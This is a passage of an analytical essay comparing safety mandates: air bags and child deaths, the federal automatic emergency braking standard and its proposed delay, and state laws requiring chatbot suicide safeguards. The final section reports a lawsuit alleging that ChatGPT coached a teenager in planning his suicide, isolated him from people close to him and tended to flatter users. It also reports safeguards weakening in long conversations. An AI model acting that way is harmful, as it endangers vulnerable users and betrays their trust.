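The total looks like a clear success, and for adults it was one. But by late 1995, crash records already showed that children up to about the age of ten were significantly more likely to die if the seat had an air bag. Kahane later compared the deaths that bags had caused in otherwise survivable crashes with all deaths in frontal crashes, for seats with the original bags from 1990 to 2003. (The two counts come from different records, so the percentages are approximate.)

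| Person | Deaths in frontal crashes | Deaths caused by the bag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Child aged 1–5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Child aged 6–10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Child aged 11–12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Passenger aged 13 or over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Driver | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |

Children accounted for 351 of these 33,611 deaths, about 1 percent. Their risk could double without visibly changing the total, so only someone who separated the figures by age would have noticed that air bags were making children as a group less safe.

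By July 2007, investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed 284 people, 180 of them children. The worst year was 1997, with 53 deaths. Air bags had saved an estimated 24,334 people over the same period, and 27,022 by July 2008. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost had risen to more than 80 to one, partly because far more cars had air bags and partly because they now killed almost no children.

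### Moving the children and changing the bags

NHTSA started with warnings. In 1991 it told parents never to put a rear-facing child seat in front of an air bag, and it required warning labels on vehicles built after August 1994. In October 1995 it began urging parents to put all children in the back seat. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups joined the campaign the following year, and the agency strengthened the labels.

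Parents of young children responded to the warnings. In 1996, 78 percent of parents thought it was safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an air bag, and by 2002 only 18 percent did. NHTSA also reports the seating positions of 363,579 children in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah. Between 1995 and 2001, the share riding in front fell from 26 to 8 percent among children up to three, from 33 to 19 percent among those aged four to seven, and only from 39 to 35 percent among those aged eight to twelve. Warnings can change behaviour a great deal, but these left many children in the front seat, including some too young to be safe there.

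From 1995, NHTSA let manufacturers install an off switch for the passenger air bag in pickups and other vehicles with no room for a child seat in the back. From January 1998, other owners could have a switch fitted at their own expense if the agency approved their request. This was more restrictive than the button NHTSA later allowed for stability control, perhaps because an adult sitting in front of a disabled bag would lose its protection.

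Changing the bags themselves required changing the test. In April 1995, Ford engineer Priya Prasad argued that bags were injuring people and that carmakers would have great difficulty passing the unbelted test with gentler ones, and proposed lowering the test speed to 25 miles an hour. The carmakers' association later proposed replacing the crash with a sled test, in which a machine slows the dummies more gradually than a typical 1990s car would when it hit a barrier. NHTSA allowed this option in March 1997. By the start of the 1999 model year, carmakers were using it for about 99 percent of new vehicles. Most carmakers reduced the gas in their bags, and peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent.

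The agency then required more advanced air bags, phased in between September 2003 and September 2006. These can stay folded when a child is in the seat, inflate gently, or detect that someone is too close. The crash test uses dummies the size of a small woman and an average man. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from air bags in vehicles of the 2004 model year or later.

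### Whether weaker bags cost adult lives

NHTSA had expected weaker bags to reduce deaths among children who were too close to the bag by about 44 percent. It also expected some extra adult deaths, because an unbelted adult might push through a weaker bag and hit the steering wheel. Its forecasts ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 percent more deaths among adults in the correct position.

That range covered very different outcomes. About 17,000 people a year were dying in the front seats in frontal crashes, and air bags in every vehicle would have cut this to about 14,000. A 2.8 percent increase from that level would mean roughly 400 more deaths a year, while a 44 percent reduction among the 90 forward-facing children in the projection would save about 40. At the low end of the range, the agency expected to save more children than it lost adults. It went ahead without knowing which end was more accurate.

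The results were much better than it had feared. Kahane found that from 1998 to 2003, vehicles certified with the sled test had 83 percent fewer child deaths from air bags, per vehicle on the road, than those with the original bags. In all frontal crashes, the risk of death for children in the front seat fell by 45 percent (90 percent bounds, 30 to 56 percent). The overall risk for drivers did not change, and for passengers aged 13 and over it fell by a statistically insignificant 5 percent.

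The best estimate is that weaker bags caused no overall increase in adult deaths, but the crash data cannot prove it. The 95 percent bounds for drivers run from a 5 percent reduction in risk to a 4 percent increase. With weaker bags in every vehicle, a 4 percent increase would mean roughly 450 more drivers killed each year. Belted drivers had 5 percent less risk, while unbelted drivers, the people most likely to suffer from a softer bag, had 5 percent more, though chance could explain that increase.

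The same figures show roughly how much the warnings and the redesign each contributed. Before 1998, the original bags killed 887 children per billion vehicle-years (one vehicle on the road for one year). From 1998 to 2003, the same kind of bag killed about 350, a drop of 60 percent with no change in the device, probably in large part because parents had moved children to the back. Vehicles with the new certification had a rate of 62, less than a fifth of that. Together, the campaign and the redesign cut the rate to about 7 percent of the original, which neither would have achieved alone.

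### Betrayal aversion

In Koehler and Gershoff's 2003 experiment with two cars, more than two-thirds of participants chose the car with nearly twice the risk of death to avoid the small chance that the air bag itself would kill them. They understood the numbers. When the options were simply a 2 percent and a 1.01 percent risk, with no safety device that could cause the death, people chose the lower one. The researchers also ran versions with vaccines and smoke alarms.

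Sunstein considers this a mistake. He thinks people take a sensible rule of thumb, that one should punish betrayals of trust, and misapply it to an object. A babysitter who steals has betrayed the family, but an air bag has no intentions, and a buyer should choose it if it lowers the total risk.

Koehler and Gershoff reply that such a death does further harm. When an air bag kills someone in a survivable crash, relatives and friends may stop trusting carmakers and regulators and feel less safe. In one of their experiments, people's negative emotions about an air bag that killed were linked to a sense that social order had broken down. The researchers claim only that it can be reasonable to give something up to avoid betrayal, not that people should avoid it whatever the sacrifice.

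Sunstein gives two answers. The first is that a buyer would have to be extraordinarily altruistic to double their own risk of death to protect other people's trust. The second is that the argument is circular, because a betrayal does this wider damage only if people are already averse to betrayal. The first answer is convincing about buyers' motives. The second is weaker as advice to a government, which has to deal with the public's reactions whether or not they are justified. If deaths from air bags lead people to disconnect the bags or distrust the next safety rule, people can be injured as a result.

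Later experiments do not settle the dispute. In five studies published in 2011, Koehler and Gershoff found that the aversion weakened when the betrayal was an omission rather than an action, when participants saw positive images, and when the risks were presented visually. These results suggest an emotional reaction more than a careful judgement about social trust. But the aversion was also weaker among people with an intuitive style of thinking, which is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's view that quick intuition causes the error. It was also weaker when people chose for someone else, whereas Sunstein had predicted that they would choose for friends or relatives much as they do for themselves.

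*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) provides some evidence that betrayal aversion can be useful. In its laboratory experiments, groups that included betrayal-averse people had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. But the participants were dealing with other people, who can behave better when they know others resent betrayal. An air bag can't change its behavior in response to resentment, though the company that designs it might.

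The choice between the two cars also differs from the real case because, in the experiment, the same person gets the protection and bears the extra risk. Refusing the bag therefore makes that person less safe. A parent who refused an early air bag in front of a six-year-old was making the child safer, so that parent would have had reason to object even without betrayal aversion.

### Was the mandate fair to children?

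The philosopher Loren Lomasky (1997) criticizes the mandate in *Sudden Impact*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. He accepts that air bags saved about 24 people for each one they killed, but objects that the government was knowingly making one identifiable group safer at the expense of another, and calls balancing life against life "odious". Polio vaccine also harms a few people, he argues, but nobody can tell in advance who they will be, so vaccination is a good bet for everyone. With air bags, regulators knew that most of those harmed would be small children. He would have made the bags optional or, failing that, allowed an off switch.

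Lomasky overstates his case in two places. He compares the mandate to deliberately infecting some people with polio to make vaccine from their tissue, but the children's deaths were a side effect of the bag's force and did nothing to help the adults whom air bags saved. He also counts short and elderly drivers among the people air bags made worse off. Yet even among unbelted women over 70 and no taller than about 5 feet 3 inches, air bags caused only about 4 percent of deaths in frontal crashes, so that group probably benefited on balance. His argument is much stronger for young children, whose overall risk rose.

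Someone who only adds up lives would still favour air bags over none. In the 1996 projection, one child's death would have to count as much as 24 other deaths to reverse the result. For the passenger bag alone the figure is only 5.6, so the case for it is weaker, and a law can require a driver's bag without requiring a passenger's. Adding up lives also means comparing all the available options. A switch for parents with no usable back seat would have saved some children with little added risk to adults, provided that people turned the bag back on. Weaker bags were a harder choice before the results came in, because the agency's own forecast included the possibility that many more adults would die than children would be saved. A regulator concerned only with the expected total might have kept the powerful bags, which would probably have been a mistake.

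Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reject this kind of addition. They hold that a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and they compare people's objections one at a time. Ex ante contractualists judge each objection by the person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick defended this approach in 2015 with an example in which a virus threatens a million children. He would permit a vaccine that gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery, even if another vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. He would not permit one that is certain to save 999,000 children and fail 1,000 whom doctors can already identify, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

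Early air bags fall between Frick's two cases. Nobody could name the children who would die, but the prospects of every young child who rode in front got worse. The increase in risk was small, about one death per 1.1 million vehicle-years. Still, most of the people air bags saved were adults who had not fastened their seat belts, which would have cut their risk of death by 45 percent. A six-year-old could not refuse the air bag and often could not choose where to sit. Judged by their prospects in childhood, children had a stronger objection to air bags than these adults had to going without them.

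A defender of the mandate could reply that the children it endangered would benefit from it as adults. If the 1996 projection held for a whole lifetime, a newborn would be about 24 times as likely to be saved by an air bag later as to be killed by one before the age of 13, so even the children would have had reason to accept the rule. This is the best contractualist defence of the mandate, but it works only if protecting adults required endangering children. The redesign suggests that most of the danger was avoidable. A child in 1996 could have had a gentler air bag or a seat in the back, and still have been protected by an air bag as an adult.

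Ex post contractualists look instead at what actually happens to people. A child killed by an air bag in a parking-lot collision has an objection as strong as anyone's, but so does an adult who dies because the car had no bag. If neither objection outweighs the other, ex post contractualists need a further principle, such as favoring the larger group. If any victim's objection is enough to reject a rule, their theory also rules out polio vaccination, which is hard to accept. The child's objection is much stronger against the design of the bag than against air bags in general. If weaker bags did protect adults equally well, nobody would have lost nearly as much from their use as the child lost from the stronger design.

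Many people also think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. By this standard, a government that requires a dangerous air bag is more to blame than one that leaves people unprotected. Ricardo Martinez, the physician who ran NHTSA during the crisis, described his problem in similar terms: "What do you do when life-saving equipment turns out to be life-taking?" He said his priority was to do no harm. Following that principle strictly would have meant removing the bags and letting many more adults die. It is more useful as a reason to give extra weight to deaths the state helps to cause, and to act quickly when it learns of them.

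NHTSA officials pointed out that parents could put children in the back seat. Most of the children who died were unrestrained, wrongly restrained or in a rear-facing seat in the front, so the adults with them bore some responsibility. But a parent's mistake does not weaken the child's claim to protection. As Lomasky notes, it was also odd for the agency to rely on parents to be careful when it had justified the powerful bags on the grounds that careless adults would not buckle up.

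Requiring air bags was reasonable when Congress passed the mandate in 1991, because the best available analysis predicted that most children would benefit. By late 1995 the crash records suggested otherwise, and Ford had already explained how the unbelted test hindered the development of gentler bags. NHTSA needed time to test gentler bags and carmakers needed time to build them, but the old test remained the only option until March 1997. By July 2007, passenger bags in vehicles from the 1996 and 1997 model years had killed 66 children, including any cases still under investigation. Those deaths are much harder to defend than the original decision to require air bags.

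## Automatic emergency braking, required before cars could meet the standard

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too lightly or not at all. NHTSA required electronic stability control only after researchers had measured its effect on crashes. For AEB, it set a standard in 2024 that cars on sale could not reliably meet, and in November 2026 it proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet it.

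### How a car decides to brake

Antilock brakes and stability control respond to the car's own movement, but AEB has to identify what is in front of the car. Most systems use a camera, a radar sensor or both. Radar measures the distance to an object and how quickly the gap is closing. Image-recognition software processes the camera's pictures, and engineers train it on large collections of labelled images to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. If the software predicts a collision, the car warns the driver, usually with a sound and a light, and brakes if the driver does not. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds force.

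Of the five car safeguards, automatic emergency braking most resembles an AI safeguard. Its software learned to recognise pedestrians from examples instead of a written definition, so its designers cannot list in advance every person it will fail to recognise. It can miss someone in the road or brake for a shadow. Engineers can make it brake more readily, which prevents more collisions but also causes more unnecessary braking.

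High speed makes that choice harder. Suppose a car heading for a stationary obstacle can slow by 18 mph every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. At speed v and braking rate a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it must start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 feet | 0.7 seconds before impact |
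| 45 mph | 83 feet | 1.3 seconds |
| 62 mph | 157 feet | 1.7 seconds |
| 90 mph | 330 feet | 2.5 seconds |

At 62 mph, the software has to start braking six times as far from an obstacle as it does at 25 mph. A pedestrian that far away looks much smaller in the camera image, and an attentive driver may be about to steer around the obstacle anyway.

### Crashes with and without AEB

The largest field studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It used a ratio method like the one in the antilock brake studies, with cars hit from behind as the control group.

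Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it (95 percent bounds, 48 to 50 percent). The reduction grew from 46 percent in the 2015 to 2017 models to 52 percent in the newest models. It was smaller for heavier vehicles and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a bus. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 55.3 percent reduction for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

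The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker. Cars with pedestrian AEB hit them 9 percent less often (3 to 14 percent). For fatal and serious crashes the estimate was 10 percent, which PARTS could not distinguish from zero. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had earlier put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 25 to 27 percent. The unadjusted PARTS counts come close to that. Cars with the system had 4,168 such crashes for 290,485 control crashes, a ratio 26 percent lower than the 12,883 for 660,072 among cars without it. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the age of the car, the driver and the conditions, so the estimate depends heavily on the quality of those adjustments.

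Darkness is the best-documented condition in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) fails. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, an analysis of IIHS track tests on 212 vehicles, notes that pedestrian AEB prevents crashes but shows no benefit at night. About 77 percent of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. A system that prevented half of the other deaths but none in the dark would therefore cut the total by only about 12 percent.

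Night performance is improving. Automotive Fleet reported that in early IIHS night tests, only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every test speed, with both low and high beams. In 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that four recent sedans performed much better than the cars it had tested in 2019 but were still inconsistent at night, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*.

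Researchers are also looking for less obvious failure cases. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found an unusually high share of cars with AEB in rear-end crashes involving older drivers, curves or wintry roads, and in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19. These results do not measure how well AEB works in those conditions, but engineers can use them to decide what to investigate.

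### Overreliance

PARTS did not observe how people drove, and its data do not show whether a driver had switched AEB off. As with stability control, though, the crash figures already reflect the effects of any carelessness that the system encouraged. With AEB, drivers' risk of a rear-end crash would have to rise by another 96 percent (0.49 / 0.51) to cancel the gain.

Two groups have less protection against drivers' overreliance on AEB: people hurt when a distracted driver drifts off the road or runs a red light, and pedestrians at night. A study of rear-end crashes does not count the first group. If AEB does not prevent pedestrian crashes after dark, a driver who relies on it makes the second group less safe. A warning in the owner's manual would help somewhat, but making the system work in the dark would help more.

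### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes hard without reason may be hit from behind. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, links to earlier reports that hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners had complained of such braking and that a judge had allowed a class action over Nissan's system to proceed. These complaints suggest that the problem is real, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars had driven.

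Even a low rate of false braking could matter because real emergencies are rare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, or about one for every 1.5 million miles. A system that halves those crashes prevents one every 3 million miles. If it also braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure), it would make 30 false stops for each crash it prevented. Total crashes would still fall if fewer than one in 30 false stops caused a crash.

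False braking could also distort the field studies. If AEB causes more cars to be hit from behind, those crashes enter the PARTS control group, where they are treated as evidence of more driving and make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB made these crashes 5 percent more common, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be 46 percent instead of 49, a small difference. But the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes would fall from 9 percent to 4, and a 10 percent increase would eliminate it. PARTS acknowledges that this control group may be imperfect for some purposes.

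### The voluntary commitment and the federal standard

In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers, which sold more than 99 percent of new light vehicles, to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of those vehicles. The companies met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago, and IIHS announced on 2 December in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that they had also met it for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. In the 2023 model year, 94 percent of new vehicles in a PARTS study had AEB and 92 percent had pedestrian AEB, according to Collision Repair Mag.

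The companies had agreed to a low bar. A system passes if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Only about 1 percent of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, while 38 percent happened where the limit was 65 or more. Many companies far exceeded the bar, partly because IIHS kept making its own ratings stricter. The 49 percent reduction comes from cars that no federal law required to have AEB.

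Congress ordered a mandate in 2021. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created a standard, FMVSS 127, that is far stricter than the commitment.

| | Voluntary commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | At least 95% of new light vehicles | All new light vehicles |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph, and brake for an imminent crash at up to 90 mph |
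| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | September 2029 (NHTSA now proposes 2031) |

Cars must also pass two tests for false braking and warn the driver of a malfunction. Carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles, though a towing mode may disable it. Stability control can have such a switch. A driver whose AEB keeps braking without cause cannot easily turn it off, so a low rate of false braking matters more under this rule.

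### What the stricter standard adds

Most of the value of the stability control mandate came from putting the equipment on cars that would have lacked it. Nearly every new car already has AEB, so the value of this mandate has to come from making the equipment better. NHTSA expected most cars to need only new software and 5 percent to need a second sensor. It estimated the cost at $354 million a year, or about $20 per vehicle if companies sell 17 million a year.

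The agency expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, beyond what existing systems achieve. It estimated net benefits of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion for each year's vehicles. The standard would still be worth having if it cost ten times as much, provided that the systems perform as required.

The added effect is modest compared with the harm it addresses. In 2019, about 1,800 people died in rear-end crashes that light vehicles caused, and light vehicles killed 4,069 pedestrians in frontal collisions. Saving 362 of these people is an engineering effect of about 6 percent. The break-even offset is 7 percent for deaths and only 4 percent for injuries. It therefore takes much less added carelessness to cancel the benefit of upgrading a safeguard people already have than to cancel the benefit of the original safeguard. But few drivers could tell a car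 that meets FMVSS 127 from one that narrowly fails, so under Hedlund's conditions most would have no reason to drive differently.

The best reason for going beyond the voluntary commitment is to protect pedestrians. The buyer pays for pedestrian AEB, but most of the protection goes to other people, so carmakers have less to gain from perfecting it. They did install the equipment, but its performance after dark lagged. While the federal rule was still being prepared, Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino considered performance standards from NHTSA critical.

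The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider its braking rule in June 2024. That November, the agency made small changes but kept the main requirements. The group's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would annoy drivers, raise prices and do little for safety, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

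Bozzella's complaint about prices is weak if NHTSA is roughly right about software. The complaint about annoyed drivers deserves more attention, since requiring earlier braking at higher speeds may well produce more false alarms. NHTSA could not check this in crash records, because it was requiring performance that cars on the road did not yet have. It had faced the same problem with roll stability control in 2007 and decided not to require that technology. A regulator that requires only what most cars can already do will learn the side effects in advance but gain little from the law. Because NHTSA required more, it had to rely on track tests, in which many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both the car ahead and the pedestrian dummy.

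### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison says, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, the dangers of unexpected stops, and whether carmakers can practicably meet the standard.

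Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, notes that carmakers already had more than five years and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

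The 90 percent figure adds little to its case, because most of those systems only had to meet the easier voluntary test. But the test results are not strong evidence for a delay either. Companies had largely designed their 2025 models before NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, so it is unsurprising that those cars fall short of a requirement for 2029. Carmakers have also known since at least March 2026, when the government told the court about its plans, that they would probably get more time, and some may have slowed down because of it.

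Better systems appear feasible. In May 2026 a version of Tesla's Model Y became the first vehicle to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, which include pedestrian braking, CollisionWeek reported. Those tests are part of the agency's consumer ratings, and passing them does not mean a car meets FMVSS 127.

NHTSA's figures give a rough upper limit for the harm from delay. Once every car on the road complies, the standard saves 362 lives a year. It also saves that many over the lifetime of one year's new cars. Two years of new cars without the required systems would therefore mean up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries over the life of those cars. Carmakers would avoid about $700 million in costs. If half of the cars met the standard early, the delay would cause half as many deaths. The harm would also be smaller if many companies could not have met the original deadline.

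A delay could still be right if early systems caused enough crashes by braking needlessly. False braking would have to increase deaths in rear-end crashes by about a fifth to cancel the lives saved, which seems unlikely. But a rise of only about 4 percent in rear-end injuries would cancel the injuries prevented, and drivers behind a car that suddenly stops are more likely to suffer a sore neck than to die. NHTSA is right to ask for data on false braking, but it would have done better to collect them from carmakers while the original deadline still applied.

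The agency could also split the deadline. Its 2023 proposal gave companies an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests in darkness, and it dropped that extra year only when it gave all companies five years to meet every requirement. It could now keep 2029 for tests in daylight and at moderate speeds, and allow until 2031 for the tests that were hardest for 2025 models. Pedestrians at night would still wait longest, although they have the most to gain, so the agency should justify the later date with evidence about false braking in the dark.

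The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which will be open for public comment for 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register. The Tire Industry Association plans to respond, according to *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 5 December. The association warns that custom tyres and wheels may interfere with driver-assistance systems, so a car that passes the test when new might not perform as well after its owner changes the wheels.

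## Self-harm safeguards in chatbots

For automatic braking, NHTSA set a standard that cars on sale could not yet reliably meet. By contrast, American states that require chatbot companies to have suicide safeguards rarely specify how well those safeguards must work. The safeguards have to identify a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

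### How the safeguards work

A self-harm safeguard has to detect a possible crisis and then respond to it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes both steps. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and suggest help. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories, and blocks answers they identify as unsafe. Minors and people who have not logged in get stronger protection.

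The mildest way for a chatbot to respond to a possible crisis is to change its answer. The company can also pass the conversation to a slower "reasoning" model, which OpenAI says applies its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Most systems give a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. Some alert a parent, and some interrupt or end the session.

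False alarms do much more harm with some of these responses than with others. An unneeded helpline number takes a few seconds to read, but an unneeded alert tells a parent about a private conversation, and ending the session could cut off someone who has told nobody else. In August 2025, OpenAI had human reviewers check threats to other people and sometimes report them to the police, but it did not report self-harm cases, citing users' privacy.

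### What the laws require

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots" (roughly, chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require a set procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. A company without such a procedure usually cannot legally offer the chatbot in that state.

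New York's AI companion law is among the simplest. It requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of self-harm and to notify those users of a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and companies that break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

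California has two laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) requires companies to publish their protocol and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. SB 243 contains that phrase, although Tobey and colleagues credit it to Hawaii alone. SB 1119 (Adam's Law) became law on 10 September 2026 and adds duties towards children, most of which begin in July 2027. The table compares the three statutes, using the text of SB 1119 reproduced by CalMatters (2026).

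| | New York | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users protected | All | All | Under 18 |
| Protocol | Detect and refer | Refer, and publish the protocol | Refer; in imminent danger, also alert a parent or offer a direct helpline connection |
| Required result | None | None | None, but "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm |
| Risk assessment | No | No | Before launch and before major changes |
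| Independent audit | No | No | By 2029, then every two years |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can sue |

None of the three sets a pass mark, such as a share of crises that the chatbot must detect. An earlier draft of SB 1119 came closer by requiring companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor, but the legislature removed that duty. Connecticut's law comes nearest to requiring a result. It bans offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Read strictly, the law could stop companies from offering minors almost any current chatbot, because a company whose own tests show occasional failures can hardly claim they were unforeseeable.

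Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to step up their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the helpline number.

It is easy to verify that a company has a protocol, but the protocol may work badly. California's SB 243 also requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A higher number could mean that more users were in crisis, that the detector had improved, or that it was raising more false alarms. According to a legislative analysis, an earlier version of the bill required independent audits and made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The last count would have been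 especially useful because it measures the chatbot's own conduct.

SB 1119's audits partly fill the gap. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law and must describe the tests it ran to see whether its protections work. But the full reports stay confidential, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032.

That exemption matters because a mandate's effect depends on what safeguards companies already have. ChatGPT was already referring people to helplines before New York's law took effect, so a law that requires only a protocol changes little for its users. Such a law does more where a smaller company would otherwise have had no safeguard. For the large companies, a mandate has to improve existing safeguards, as NHTSA is trying to do with automatic braking. Audits could help with that, but for several years they will not cover the smaller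 companies, whose safeguards outsiders may know least about.

### Performance in tests

OpenAI has published figures on its own safeguards. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged that 91 percent of the answers followed the company's rules, up from 77 percent for the previous version, so failures fell by about three-fifths. In a smaller test, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated that answers in real conversations fell short of its rules 65 percent less often.

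OpenAI tested ChatGPT on cases that its models found hard, so the 9 percent failure rate does not mean that ChatGPT failed 9 percent of people in crisis. OpenAI warns in its technical documentation that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The figures are also limited because the company wrote the rules, picked the conversations and built the grader. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, but when they rated answers, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A legislature that wanted to require "good answers" would first have to decide which answers are good, and clinicians disagree about that.

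RAND, a research organisation independent of the AI companies, found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). The National Institute of Mental Health funded the study, which was published in August 2025. The companies have since replaced the models RAND studied, so the result is a poor guide to chatbots at the end of 2026.

Long conversations are the best-documented failure case. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The company also said its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should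 have blocked.

Two months later, in October, OpenAI said its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe answers in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent. It gave no starting rate, but a rate that rises by half cannot have started above 67 percent, or it would now exceed 100. The May test must therefore have been much harder than the October one, or different in kind, and the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT responds when danger emerges gradually.

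Some people reveal a crisis over several conversations that each look harmless alone. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In the company's tests, the summaries increased safe answers across conversations about suicide and self-harm by 39 percent, but OpenAI again did not report the starting level. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could cause a false alarm later.

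SB 1119 addresses the same weakness by limiting children's use. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not draw on earlier conversations except for information needed to keep the child safe. That exception should leave room for safety summaries. But the one-hour limit is rough, because neither OpenAI's account nor the law specifies how long a conversation can run before a safeguard starts to fail.

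### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege in the complaint that the chatbot systematically isolated him from the people close to him. They also accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

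OpenAI disputes this account and, in its court filing, blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says the complaint quotes the conversations selectively, and that the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check which account is more accurate. OpenAI's admission about long conversations, published the day the parents sued, was a general statement and does not establish what happened in this case.

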